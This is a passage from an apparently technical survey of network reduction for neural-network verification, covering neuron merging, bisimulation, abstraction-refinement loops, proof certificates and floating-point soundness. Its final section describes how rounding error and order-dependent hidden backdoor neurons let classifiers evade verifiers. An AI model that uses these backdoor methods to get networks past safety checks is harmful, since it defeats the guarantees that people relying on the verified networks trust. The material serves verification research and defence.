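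Merging h1 and h2 gives an incoming weight in [−1, 1] and outgoing weights of 2, [0, 2] and [0, 2]. Suppose x = 1. With ReLU, the true outputs are (1, 1, 0), and the merged network can match them with an incoming weight of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0. With a leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers, h1 is 1 and h2 is −0.5, so the true outputs are (0.5, 1, −0.5). The merged network can't match these because it gets y2 and y3 by multiplying the same number by two non-negative weights, so they can't have opposite signs. The proof fails at step 3 because the average activation is 0.25, which would require outgoing weights of 4 for y2 and −2 for y3, both outside [0, 2].

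Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that, for any activation function that outputs both positive and negative numbers, some network can be grouped so that the merged network's output does not include the true output, provided the shapes are at least as precise as intervals. Other networks with the same activation function may still be safe to merge.

Their repair is to shift the activations until none is negative. Take a number C that no activation falls below on the input region of interest, add |C| to every activation, and subtract the effect again in the next layer. If x lies between −1 and 1, the leaky ReLU above never outputs less than −0.5. For x = 1, the shifted activations are 1.5 and 0, and the outputs become

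y1 = h1 + h2 − 1, y2 = h1 − 0.5, y3 = h2 − 0.5

The merged neuron now has to output the average, 0.75, which it does when its incoming weight is 0.25. Outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0 then give 0.5, 1 and −0.5, as required. The shift needs at most one extra neuron per layer. For leaky ReLU, the shift also limits the guarantee to the region where C is valid, whereas the original construction with ReLU covers every input. Tanh never goes below −1, so with C = −1 the shift works for all inputs.

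Step 1 can fail if the activation function has a jump. Suppose σ leaves numbers that are at least 1 unchanged and replaces the rest with 0. For x = 1, the true y1 is 1, but the merged neuron can only output 0 or 1, which the outgoing weight doubles to 0 or 2. Sotoudeh and Thakur fix this by letting the function output any value between 0 and 1 at the jump.

Their paper leaves the effect on verification time to future work, but Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal did run experiments. They had to handle products of an unknown weight and an unknown activation. When activations are non-negative, the smallest and largest weights give the smallest and largest sums, so linear constraints with on/off variables can encode the problem. Inputs that can be negative would have to be shifted first. They took an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and merged neurons at random into between 2 and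 32 groups, presumably per layer. Their solver never finished on the original network but did finish on the merged ones. More groups gave a lower upper bound on the output, but with only two groups the bound varied by a factor of two depending on the random grouping. The lower bound was always 0, which is uninformative because their definition also applies a ReLU to the output. They did not use these bounds to prove a safety requirement.

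Merging too many neurons makes the output bounds too loose to be useful. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) discusses a later method with interval weights that shrank ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons in total but produced output sets with a radius of up to 10¹⁷.

### Removing neurons for a single query

Ladner and Althoff get much tighter results by building a new reduced network for each query. Their method is part of the verification tool CORA and works with any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time. Let P be the query's input region, and let [lᵢ, uᵢ] contain every activation that neuron i can have on P. To remove a set B of neurons from a layer, CORA deletes them and adds their possible contributions to the biases of the next layer. The pre-activation of neuron j in that layer becomes

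(sum of wⱼᵢ·hᵢ over the neurons i that remain) + bⱼ + (sum of wⱼᵢ·[lᵢ, uᵢ] over the neurons i in B)

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j. The last sum is an interval, and the other weights and biases don't change. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, treat the result as an abstract network that outputs a set for each input. They prove that removing more neurons can only enlarge this set, so the true output always stays inside it and the transfer rule applies.

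Interval biases are easier to analyse than interval weights because they only add to a sum. A verifier can treat each bias as an extra input, so CORA can export its reduced networks to other tools.

In the running example, both activations lie in [0, 1] when the inputs range over the whole square. Removing both neurons leaves just the interval bias [0, 1] + [0, 1], so we know only that y lies in [0, 2]. The bound is much tighter near (1, 0). If x1 is between 0.9 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.1, the pre-activation of h2 is at most −0.8, so h2 is always zero. Removing it adds the interval [0, 0] and loses no precision. In this region h1 lies in [0.8, 1], so removing h1 as well still leaves y between 0.8 and 1, which proves that the class is "different". The reduced network is valid only in this region, because h2 can be nonzero elsewhere.

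Ladner and Althoff describe the method as merging neurons with similar values, but neither its soundness nor the size of its error depends on that similarity, because the formula adds each neuron's own interval separately. The error depends on the widths of the neurons' ranges and the sizes of their outgoing weights. CORA looks for groups of neurons whose ranges all fit inside a window [c − δ, c + δ]. The centre c is usually 0 for ReLU and 0 or 1 for the sigmoid, the values at which the sigmoid levels off. This window helps by limiting each range to a width of 2δ, and removing a single neuron with an equally narrow range would be just as safe.

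CORA finds the ranges by propagating intervals one layer ahead, so it doesn't need to run its more computationally demanding zonotope analysis on the full layer. The table shows results for two MNIST classifiers with six layers of 200 neurons, averaged over 100 images. "Verified" is the number of images verified with the reduced network, as a percentage of those verified with the original.

| Largest pixel change | δ | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: verified |
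|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13% | 98% | 31% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 59% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

With ReLU, δ hardly affects how many neurons remain, because most of the removed neurons are always off on the input region and removing them doesn't change the output. The sigmoid network has no such neurons, so a larger δ removes more neurons and makes more proofs fail. A smaller input region helps both networks because it narrows the range of values each neuron can take.

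Some networks shrink much further. On MNIST classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons, CORA kept 5% to 15% of the neurons for pixel changes of up to 0.01, and still verified all the images. Convolutional networks needed windows centred on arbitrary values, since few of their neurons were near 0 or 1. For one convolutional network, CORA also compressed the input from 784 pixels to an average of 28 values, and the total time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. The gain was smaller on an ACAS Xu property, where CORA kept 61% of the neurons and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. All these times are for CORA alone, so they don't show how it compares with the fastest verifiers.

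A reduced network remains valid on any part of the region it was built for, so a verifier that splits the region can reuse it on each part. Ladner and Althoff also reused one for a network that controls a hovering quadrotor. They built it for a slightly enlarged set of the quadrotor's possible states, and it was valid for 60% of the later control steps.

### Ordinary networks with a bounded difference

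Instead of a network that outputs sets, we can look for a smaller ordinary network and prove that it equals the original or stays close to it. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, does this with bisimulation, a notion of step-by-step equivalence that computer scientists use to compare processes. A grouping of neurons is a bisimulation if any two neurons in the same group have

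- the same activation function,
- the same bias, and
- the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

The individual weights may differ. In Prabhakar's example, one neuron receives weights 1 and 3 from a group of two, and another receives 2 and 2, so both totals are 4. The reduced network has one neuron per group and uses the totals as its weights, while the inputs and outputs stay unmerged. Neurons in the same group always have equal activations, so replacing their separate weights with the total doesn't change what the next layer receives. The two networks therefore compute the same function, and, as with a TADS, every property of that function carries over in both directions.

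Prabhakar also gives an algorithm for finding the best such grouping. It starts by putting all neurons of a layer with the same bias and activation function in one group, then splits any group whose members have different totals, until no such group is left. The result is the smallest network that bisimulation can produce, though a smaller equivalent network may exist. For example, ReLU(2·x1 − 2·x2) is always twice ReLU(x1 − x2), so a network with both neurons needs only one of them. Bisimulation keeps both because their incoming weights differ. Prabhakar acknowledges that bisimulation merges few neurons in many networks.

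Approximate bisimulation merges more by letting the biases and totals within a group differ by up to δ. There may then be no single best grouping. With one input, incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and δ = 0.2, we can merge the first two neurons or the last two, but not all three. The reduced network also depends on which member of the group supplies the weights, and its outputs are no longer exact. For ReLU networks, Prabhakar's bound on the error after k layers comes from the recurrence

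e₀ = 0
eₖ = 2a·eₖ₋₁ + b

which gives eₖ = b·((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1). (The published theorem has 2/a where its own recurrence gives 2a.) Here a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight, and b is (p·M + 1)·δ, where p is the largest number of groups in a layer and M is a bound on the activations. Prabhakar takes M to be a constant times the size of the input, which needs a correction when the biases aren't zero. The bound is meant to cover every input, but it becomes looser as the input grows.

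The bound also grows exponentially with depth. For example, a network might have six layers of 50 neurons, with each layer merged into 25 groups, weights of at most 0.5 in absolute value and activations of at most 1. Then a is 25, and the bound on the output error is about 8.3 million even with δ = 0.001. Prabhakar's paper has no experiments. Chau and colleagues prove a better bound for their own method but still describe it as not very practical.

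*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this worst-case formula by computing a bound for two particular networks. It combines them into one network and uses the verifier NNV to bound how far apart their outputs can be. The small network can come from any compression method. For a random network with five layers of 50 neurons, compressed to two layers of 10, the bound was 26.12. The original's output is therefore within 26.12 of the small network's, and a proof about the small network applies to the original only if it leaves a margin of more than 26.12.

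### Similar weights and similar behaviour

Bisimulation compares neurons by their weights, which Chau and colleagues call a syntactic comparison. A semantic comparison uses their activations on sample inputs. An earlier method, DeepAbstract, clusters neurons with similar activations and keeps one from each cluster. Chau and colleagues instead replace a neuron with a linear combination of other neurons in its layer, so one remaining neuron can help replace many others.

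Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 feed two outputs with weights (1, 2), (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), and that on the sample, neuron 1's activation is close to half of neuron 2's plus all of neuron 3's. We can then delete neuron 1 and add its outgoing weights to those of the other two in the same proportions. Neuron 2's weights become (−1, 3) + 0.5·(1, 2) = (−0.5, 4), and neuron 3's become (−2, 1) + (1, 2) = (−1, 3). The outputs don't change for inputs where the relation holds exactly. For other inputs, each output is off by the error in the relation times neuron 1's weight to that output, and later layers may amplify this.

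A relation that holds on the sample can fail on other inputs. This happens in the running example if someone drops h2 after sampling only inputs with x1 ≥ x2. Weights can be misleading too. The incoming weights of h2 are −1 times those of h1, but h2 is not −h1, because each neuron applies a ReLU to its weighted sum. A ReLU preserves scaling by a positive number, as with the two redundant neurons above, but in general it doesn't preserve negative multiples or sums.

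Chau and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison on standard image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR. Comparing activations preserved the network's behaviour on typical images much better than comparing weights, and linear combinations allowed larger reductions than single representatives. The error on new images was close to the error on the images used to build the smaller network, and usually lower. This is good evidence about ordinary images from the same source, but much weaker evidence about adversarial examples, which an attacker constructs because the network handles them differently from ordinary images.

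A guarantee can hold beyond the sample used to choose the groups. With ReLU, the interval-weight construction is sound for any grouping, including one found by clustering activations, so a poor sample would only make the bounds looser. The guarantee is limited to the sample when the new weights rely on a relation seen only there and nobody has proved an error bound for other inputs.

Adding such a bound can eliminate most of the reduction. Ladner and Althoff report that DeepAbstract shrinks networks substantially without a guarantee, but keeps 80% to 90% of the neurons with one. CORA matched the larger reductions while providing a guarantee, but each of its networks covers only a small region around one image.

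## Verifying a smaller network and refining it when the answer is inconclusive

When a verifier fails to prove a property of an over-approximating smaller network, the violation it finds may not occur in the original network. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses such a spurious violation to choose a more precise network, which the verifier then checks. Clarke and colleagues introduced the method in 2000 for conventional systems. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz adapted it to networks with merged neurons in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019).

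### The loop

1. Merge neurons to build a small network whose safety implies the safety of the original.
2. Run a verifier on the small network. If it proves that there is no violation, the original is safe too, so stop.
3. Otherwise, run the verifier's counterexample through the original network. If the original also violates the property, the violation is real, so stop.
4. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. Split some of the merged neurons and go back to step 2.

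The loop ends because all the merging happens in step 1 and every visit to step 4 undoes at least one merge, so after finitely many visits no merges are left. The network then computes the same function as the original, so a counterexample can't be spurious. This assumes a complete verifier that always finishes. With an incomplete one, the loop may end without an answer.

If refinement continues until it restores the original network, it takes longer than verifying the original directly, because the inconclusive rounds add to the time of the final check. The added time depends on how quickly verification time grows with network size. If verification time doubled with each restored neuron, all the inconclusive rounds together would take less time than the final check, but with slower growth, many rounds could each take almost as long as verifying the original.

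### Merging so that the output never falls

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz assume that the network has one output y and that the forbidden outputs are those with y > c. Adding a few neurons can put other properties in this form. For example, ReLU(y2 − y1) is above zero exactly when y2 exceeds y1. The small network is an over-approximation if its output is never below the original's. Its weights can be single numbers, as in an ordinary network, so any verifier can analyse it.

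To build it, we need to know whether raising a given neuron's activation raises or lowers the output. Most neurons do both, through different connections. The construction therefore replaces each hidden neuron with copies that have the same incoming weights but share out the outgoing ones:

1. One copy takes the positive outgoing weights and another takes the negative ones.
2. Working backwards from the output, each copy splits again, so that it feeds only neurons that raise the output or only neurons that lower it.

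Each copy now moves the output in only one direction, so we can label the copy increasing or decreasing. The network still computes the same function, but it may have four times as many hidden neurons.

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer, their outgoing weights have the same sign, and they push the output in the same direction, increasing or decreasing. Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are increasing, and the smaller if they are decreasing. Biases follow the same rule, and outgoing weights are added together. A merged increasing neuron is at least as active as either of the neurons it replaces, and a merged decreasing neuron is at most as active, so in both cases the output can only rise or stay the same. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

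In the running example, h1 and h2 are both increasing. The larger of 1 and −1 is 1, so the merged network is

y′ = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2)

If both inputs lie in [0, 0.1], y′ is at most 0.4, which proves that the class is "same". If they lie in [0, 0.4], the verifier may return the counterexample (0.4, 0.4), where y′ is 1.6. The original network outputs 0 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the only merged neuron then restores the original network.

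The rule works only if the values entering a merged neuron are non-negative, because multiplying a negative value by a larger weight gives a smaller result. Values from a ReLU layer are always non-negative, but the network's inputs may be negative. At the input (−1, 0), for example, y′ is 0 while the original network outputs 1. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz mention non-negative values in a figure caption, but their lemma omits the condition and is stated for every input. Shifting the inputs to make them non-negative, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do with negative activations, avoids the problem.

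The choice of which neurons to merge and split affects only speed. Suppose three increasing neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). One heuristic first merges the pair with the closest weights, here the first and third, whose weights differ by at most 1. Merging all three gives (4, −1). If the input (1, 0) is then a spurious counterexample, the refinement step multiplies the difference in each incoming weight between an original neuron and the merged one by the difference in their activations. It splits off the neuron with the largest product. The original activations are 1, 4 and 2, and the merged activation is 4. The largest products for the three neurons are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the first neuron is split off.

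### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tested the loop on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They used Marabou as the verifier and limited each query to 20 hours. Each original network has 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs. The median times cover only queries that both methods solved.

| | Advice for distant aircraft (90 queries) | Robustness (900 queries) |
|---|---|---|
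| Solved with the loop | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with the loop | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the last network | 385 neurons | 104 neurons |

On the first set, the loop did clearly better, even though its final network was on average larger than the original. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz suggest that these networks were easier to verify because many neurons were still merged. On the robustness queries, the loop was much faster on those it solved, but it left 95 unsolved, compared with 7 for Marabou alone. Its median time was low partly because the chosen inputs were easy ones, where the best advice was far ahead of the second best. The times also exclude the work of building the networks and cover only verification.

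A more cautious version of step 1 stops merging as soon as one of a set of sample inputs violates the property in the small network. This version needs fewer refinements, but merging as much as possible was almost always faster on these networks.

### Reducing the cost of the loop

The fourfold growth before any merging is a large drawback. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) limits it to a factor of two by sorting neurons only into increasing and decreasing. An increasing neuron may have positive weights to other increasing neurons and negative weights to decreasing ones, since both kinds of connection raise the output. The paper's tool, NARv, can also freeze a neuron by replacing it with a constant, using the top of the neuron's range if it is increasing and the bottom if it is decreasing, and adding the result to the next layer's biases. CORA's interval biases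 keep both ends of the range, but NARv needs only one because only an upper bound on the output matters.

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with the 2019 method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each size of input change, with a one-hour time limit. The original networks each have 300 hidden neurons.

| Largest input change | Solved: NARv | Solved: 2019 method | Average time: NARv | Average time: 2019 method | Last network: NARv | Last network: 2019 method |
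|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 884 | 50 s | 1,373 s | 271 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 731 | 88 s | 1,980 s | 210 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 368 | 105 s | 2,836 s | 212 | 784 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 233 | 169 s | 3,035 s | 229 | 684 |

The 2019 method usually finished with a network more than twice the size of the original. That is far above the average of 104 in the 2019 robustness results, and it is unclear why the figures differ.

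On an MNIST classifier with 512 hidden neurons, Liu and colleagues compared NARv with direct verification by Marabou. For pixel changes of up to 0.02, both solved all 25 queries, but NARv took 100 seconds on average and Marabou alone took 60. For changes of up to 0.05, NARv solved 20 queries within the ten-hour limit and Marabou alone solved 7. The loop therefore seems most useful for hard queries. The experiments used only the solvers Marabou and Planet, so they don't show whether merging would help the newer bound-based verifiers.

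Liu and colleagues also showed that the order of merging can affect the small network when neighbouring layers both have merges. This corrects Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, who treat the final grouping of neurons as enough to determine the network. Suppose increasing neurons a and b feed increasing neurons c and d, with weight 1 from a to c and from b to d, and 0 otherwise. Merging c and d first gives a and b an outgoing weight of 1 each, and merging a and b then adds these to 2. In the other order, the final weight is 1. Undoing merges in an arbitrary order may produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation, so NARv records which merges it must undo first.

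Another drawback is that the verifier starts from scratch after every refinement. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reuses some of its earlier conclusions. Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation occurs when a certain merged increasing neuron is active. After that neuron is split, no violation can occur when both parts are active, because the same input would have activated the merged neuron and given the coarser network an output at least as high. The verifier can skip that case, provided its other case splits match those of the earlier search. The argument seems to support a stronger rule, that the verifier can skip any case in which at least one part is active, because either part alone would have activated the merged neuron. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, reuse cut timeouts from 125 to 102, although the bookkeeping took nearly a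 tenth of the running time.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, try to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the threshold as well as the network. Their example has one input x between 20 and 21, and outputs above 800 are forbidden:

original: y = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x)
merged: y′ = 7·ReLU(10x)

The original network's output never exceeds 714, but the merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20. The basic loop finds this spurious counterexample, restores the original network and verifies it, so it does more work than a direct check. Cohen and colleagues first compute bounds on both networks. The merged output is at least 1,400 and the original output is at most 714, so the merged output exceeds the original by at least 686 on every input. The threshold for the merged network can therefore rise by 686, to 1,486. The merged output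 never exceeds 1,470, so the proof succeeds.

However, the bound of 714 already proves that the original stays below 800. Whenever a raised threshold leads to a proof, the bound on the original is enough by itself. Let c be the threshold before it is raised, u the upper bound on the original's output, and l the lower bound on the merged network's output, with l > u. The raised threshold is c + l − u. If the merged output never exceeds it, then l ≤ c + l − u, so u ≤ c.

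Cohen and colleagues report that their tool finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the 2019 method. Judging by the algebra, much of this gain seems to come from better bounds. Their own comparison fits this reading, since the tool finished 397 ACAS Xu queries with plain intervals, the same number as the 2019 method, and 851 with a more precise way of computing bounds. Raising the threshold may still help find real violations, because it changes which inputs the verifier returns.

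The loop also works with other abstractions. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) removes connections, along with any neurons that no longer reach the output, and restores some of them after a spurious counterexample. *Layered Abstraction Technique for Effective Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yeon, Chae and Bae, 2022) keeps every neuron but switches between three approximations of the activation function. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats branch and bound as the same kind of loop and uses the spurious counterexample to choose the next neuron to split on. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction and refinement to search for input features that suffice for a decision.

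### Proofs that another program can check

When the loop returns "safe", the user has to trust both the verifier and the program that merged the neurons. The faulty answers in the 2026 competition show that this is a practical concern. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree-shaped certificate for a "safe" answer. The branches are the verifier's case splits, and each leaf has a Farkas certificate ruling out a violation in that case. Isac and colleagues note that such proofs tend to be extremely large. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's certificates in the theorem prover Imandra, which allowed them to prove the checker correct.

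A certificate for a small network doesn't cover the original unless someone also proves that the abstraction is sound. The 2025 framework of Elboher and colleagues therefore combines two proofs:

- The abstraction proof shows that if the small network is safe, so is the original.
- The verification proof shows that the small network is safe.

The two proofs are joined by modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B) to show that the original network is safe, so they can come from different tools. The proposed algorithm first runs a verifier without producing a proof, which is faster. It tries to generate both proofs only if the verifier returns "safe", and if either attempt fails, it refines the network and continues.

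Elboher and colleagues work this out for CORA's interval-bias networks, with Marabou as the verifier. The abstraction proof starts from the original network, with each bias written as an interval of zero width, and proceeds one layer at a time. At each layer, the checker confirms that the remaining weights match the original's and that the interval added to the next layer equals the removed neurons' ranges times their outgoing weights. These checks establish that the final output set contains the original's output. The checker doesn't need to decide which neurons to remove, and it can use exact arithmetic. The framework can turn each interval bias into a pair of inequalities to give the small network to Marabou.

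An error in the paper's worked example shows why these checks are useful. The three removed neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so the correct interval is [−0.55, −0.45]. The inequalities printed for Marabou use [−0.05, 0.45] instead. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the remaining neurons contribute 0.7 and the original network outputs 0.2. The correct interval allows outputs from 0.15 to 0.25, but the printed one allows outputs from 0.65 to 1.15, which excludes the true value. A checker that compared Marabou's query with the abstract network would reject the query.

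In the 2025 paper, Elboher and colleagues leave implementation and experiments to future work, including measurements of proof size and checking time, so their expectation that smaller networks will have much smaller proofs is untested. The peer-reviewed version, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, describes the same framework, and no implementation seems to have followed. In related work, *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates that can still be combined across refinements. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) still lists using checked solver proofs in its tool, Vehicle, as future work.

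### Why a safe network is safe

A proof shows that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output, but it may show little about how the network avoids one. In the running example, 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) is enough to prove the class "same" when both inputs are at most 0.1. This small network adds the inputs, while the original computes the distance between them. Someone who took the small network as an explanation would expect the original's output to be highest at (0.1, 0.1), where it is 0. The proof works because both the sum and the distance are small in that region.

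If two neurons are still merged in the final grouping when the proof succeeds, the difference between them wasn't needed to prove that property in that region. That difference may still matter for another property, and a different order of merging might have left other neurons together. In lecture slides on *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Madhukar (2022) remarks that it would be good to identify which neurons are important, as well as how the network behaves.

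*BlockCert* (2025) notes that verification methods typically treat the network as a single object and reason about its worst-case behaviour. It instead extracts a replacement for each block of a transformer and certifies how closely the replacement matches the original block on a given dataset. The certificate covers only that dataset, whereas a verifier's proof covers every input in the region.

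## Whether a proof about real numbers holds for the network as it runs

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network is a program that stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. The real-valued function is an abstraction of this program, but not an over-approximation, because it gives a single exact output that usually differs slightly from the program's. The first assumption of the transfer rule therefore fails, so a proof about the function doesn't automatically cover the program. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

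### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The formats float16, float32 and float64 have 11, 24 and 53 significant digits. When an exact result needs more digits than that, the computer normally rounds it to the nearest number it can represent. Unless the result is too large for the format or extremely close to zero,

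computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ 2⁻ᵖ

where p is the number of digits. In float32, one operation is therefore off by at most about 0.00000006 of its own result.

The error can be much larger relative to the final answer when large numbers cancel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and float32 keeps only 24. The result also depends on the order of operations. In float64, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software libraries order operations for speed, so the order varies with the hardware and the number of inputs processed together. With parallel processing, it can change from one run to the next.

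A single rounding can break a property proved with no margin. In the running example, the property "if x1 = 1 and x2 is below 0.5, the class is 'different'" is true over the real numbers, since y = 1 − x2 is then above 0.5. The largest float32 number below 0.5 is 0.5 − 2⁻²⁵, and for that x2 the exact output is 0.5 + 2⁻²⁵. This is halfway between two neighbouring float32 numbers, 0.5 and 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴. The usual rule for ties rounds it to 0.5, so the program outputs "same".

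### The first attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such failures systematically. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. The attack had three steps:

1. Take an image that the verifier certifies as robust, and dim it until the verifier only just certifies it.
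2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings this image closest to misclassification.
3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding error tips the network into the wrong class.

Tests of five implementations of the same convolution, using 32 images from each of two datasets, found a false robustness claim in 82 of the 320 cases. Thirty-two of the 82 involved a fast GPU algorithm with larger rounding errors than the other implementations.

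A complete verifier is vulnerable to this attack because it certifies images right up to the boundary. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds happened to block the attack. They no longer blocked it when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves.

### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed program can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic achieves only theoretical soundness.

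To test for the second, they added hidden "detector" neurons to an MNIST classifier. A detector computes a sum whose result depends on the precision or on the order of additions, and one of the results switches on a backdoor. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

In float64, the hardest detector adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³. The result in that order is 512. If 2⁵³ is added first, rounding discards each 1 and the result is 0. No step in the written order needs rounding, so interval arithmetic in that order gives exactly [512, 512], which does not contain the 0.

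They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. A configuration detected the backdoor if it certified none of the images.

| Backdoor depends on | Configurations that detected it | Settings in which it switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 | one of two precisions, by design |
| Order, easiest | 10 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order, harder | 4 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

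On one graphics processor, processing ten images at once instead of one switched off the easiest backdoor. The hardest one never switched on in any of the eight settings, so the last row shows only that the verifiers don't cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck. All these attacks require control of the weights, so they matter most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted source.

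Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows it exactly, with the same precision and rounding rules. When the order is unknown, sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the lowest possible result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find. Continental, a company that collaborates with their university, announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, designed to handle changes of order (Continental slides, 2026).

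### A margin larger than the rounding error

A verifier doesn't need to find the worst order if it has an error bound that holds for every order. In the running example, only the subtraction can round, since the last step adds zero to a number. With inputs between 0 and 1, the float32 output is therefore within 2⁻²⁴ of the exact one. The earlier proof that y never exceeds 0.4 when both inputs lie in [0, 0.4] leaves a margin of 0.1 below the threshold, more than a million times the possible error, so the program also returns "same" throughout that region. Adding a margin also repairs the property that failed. If x2 must be at most 0.4999, rather than only below 0.5, then y is at least 0.5001 and the program returns "different".

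Murray extends this argument to whole networks. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin between two class scores can change as the input moves. In exact arithmetic, an input is robust to changes of size ε if its margin exceeds L·ε for every competing class. The floating-point program has no such constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The argument therefore goes through the exact network:

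1. At the original input, the exact margin is at least the computed margin minus an error bound E₁.
2. At any input within ε, the exact margin is lower by at most L·ε.
3. At that second input, the computed margin is at least the exact margin minus an error bound E₂.

The program is robust if its computed margin exceeds L·ε + E₁ + E₂. A separate check rules out results too large for the format.

The error bounds use the classical result that adding n products in floating point, in any order, gives an error of at most (1 + 2⁻ᵖ)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for results near zero. For the hardest detector above, this bound is about 1,028. The range 512 ± 1,028 includes 0, so a verifier using this bound could not rule out the backdoor.

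Ordinary training seems to produce few dangerous cases. In a search across three naturally trained image classifiers, Murray found no test images that an exact-arithmetic certifier wrongly certified at the usual perturbation sizes. False certificates existed for specially constructed images, but only for perturbations between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

Murray then added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic these changes nearly cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers amplified the rounding error, and the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates. After similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The new method certified nothing on the altered networks at these perturbation sizes.

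As a result, some inputs lose their certificates. The last column shows how many inputs stay certified when the method also runs the network in float64 to measure the rounding error more closely.

| Test set | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for float32 rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
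| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs have many large values compared with the change being certified, and the error bound grows with those values. The size of the network is not the cause, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters.

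Each check takes a few milliseconds. The verifier DeepPoly, which adds rounding terms to each product in its analysis, kept 99.6% of its certified accuracy on MNIST but 1.3% to 70% on four other image networks. It lost this much even though Murray undercounted its rounding errors. Neither method certified anything in float16. Murray's theory covers fully connected networks under standard rounding rules, but not operations that specialised hardware fuses. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

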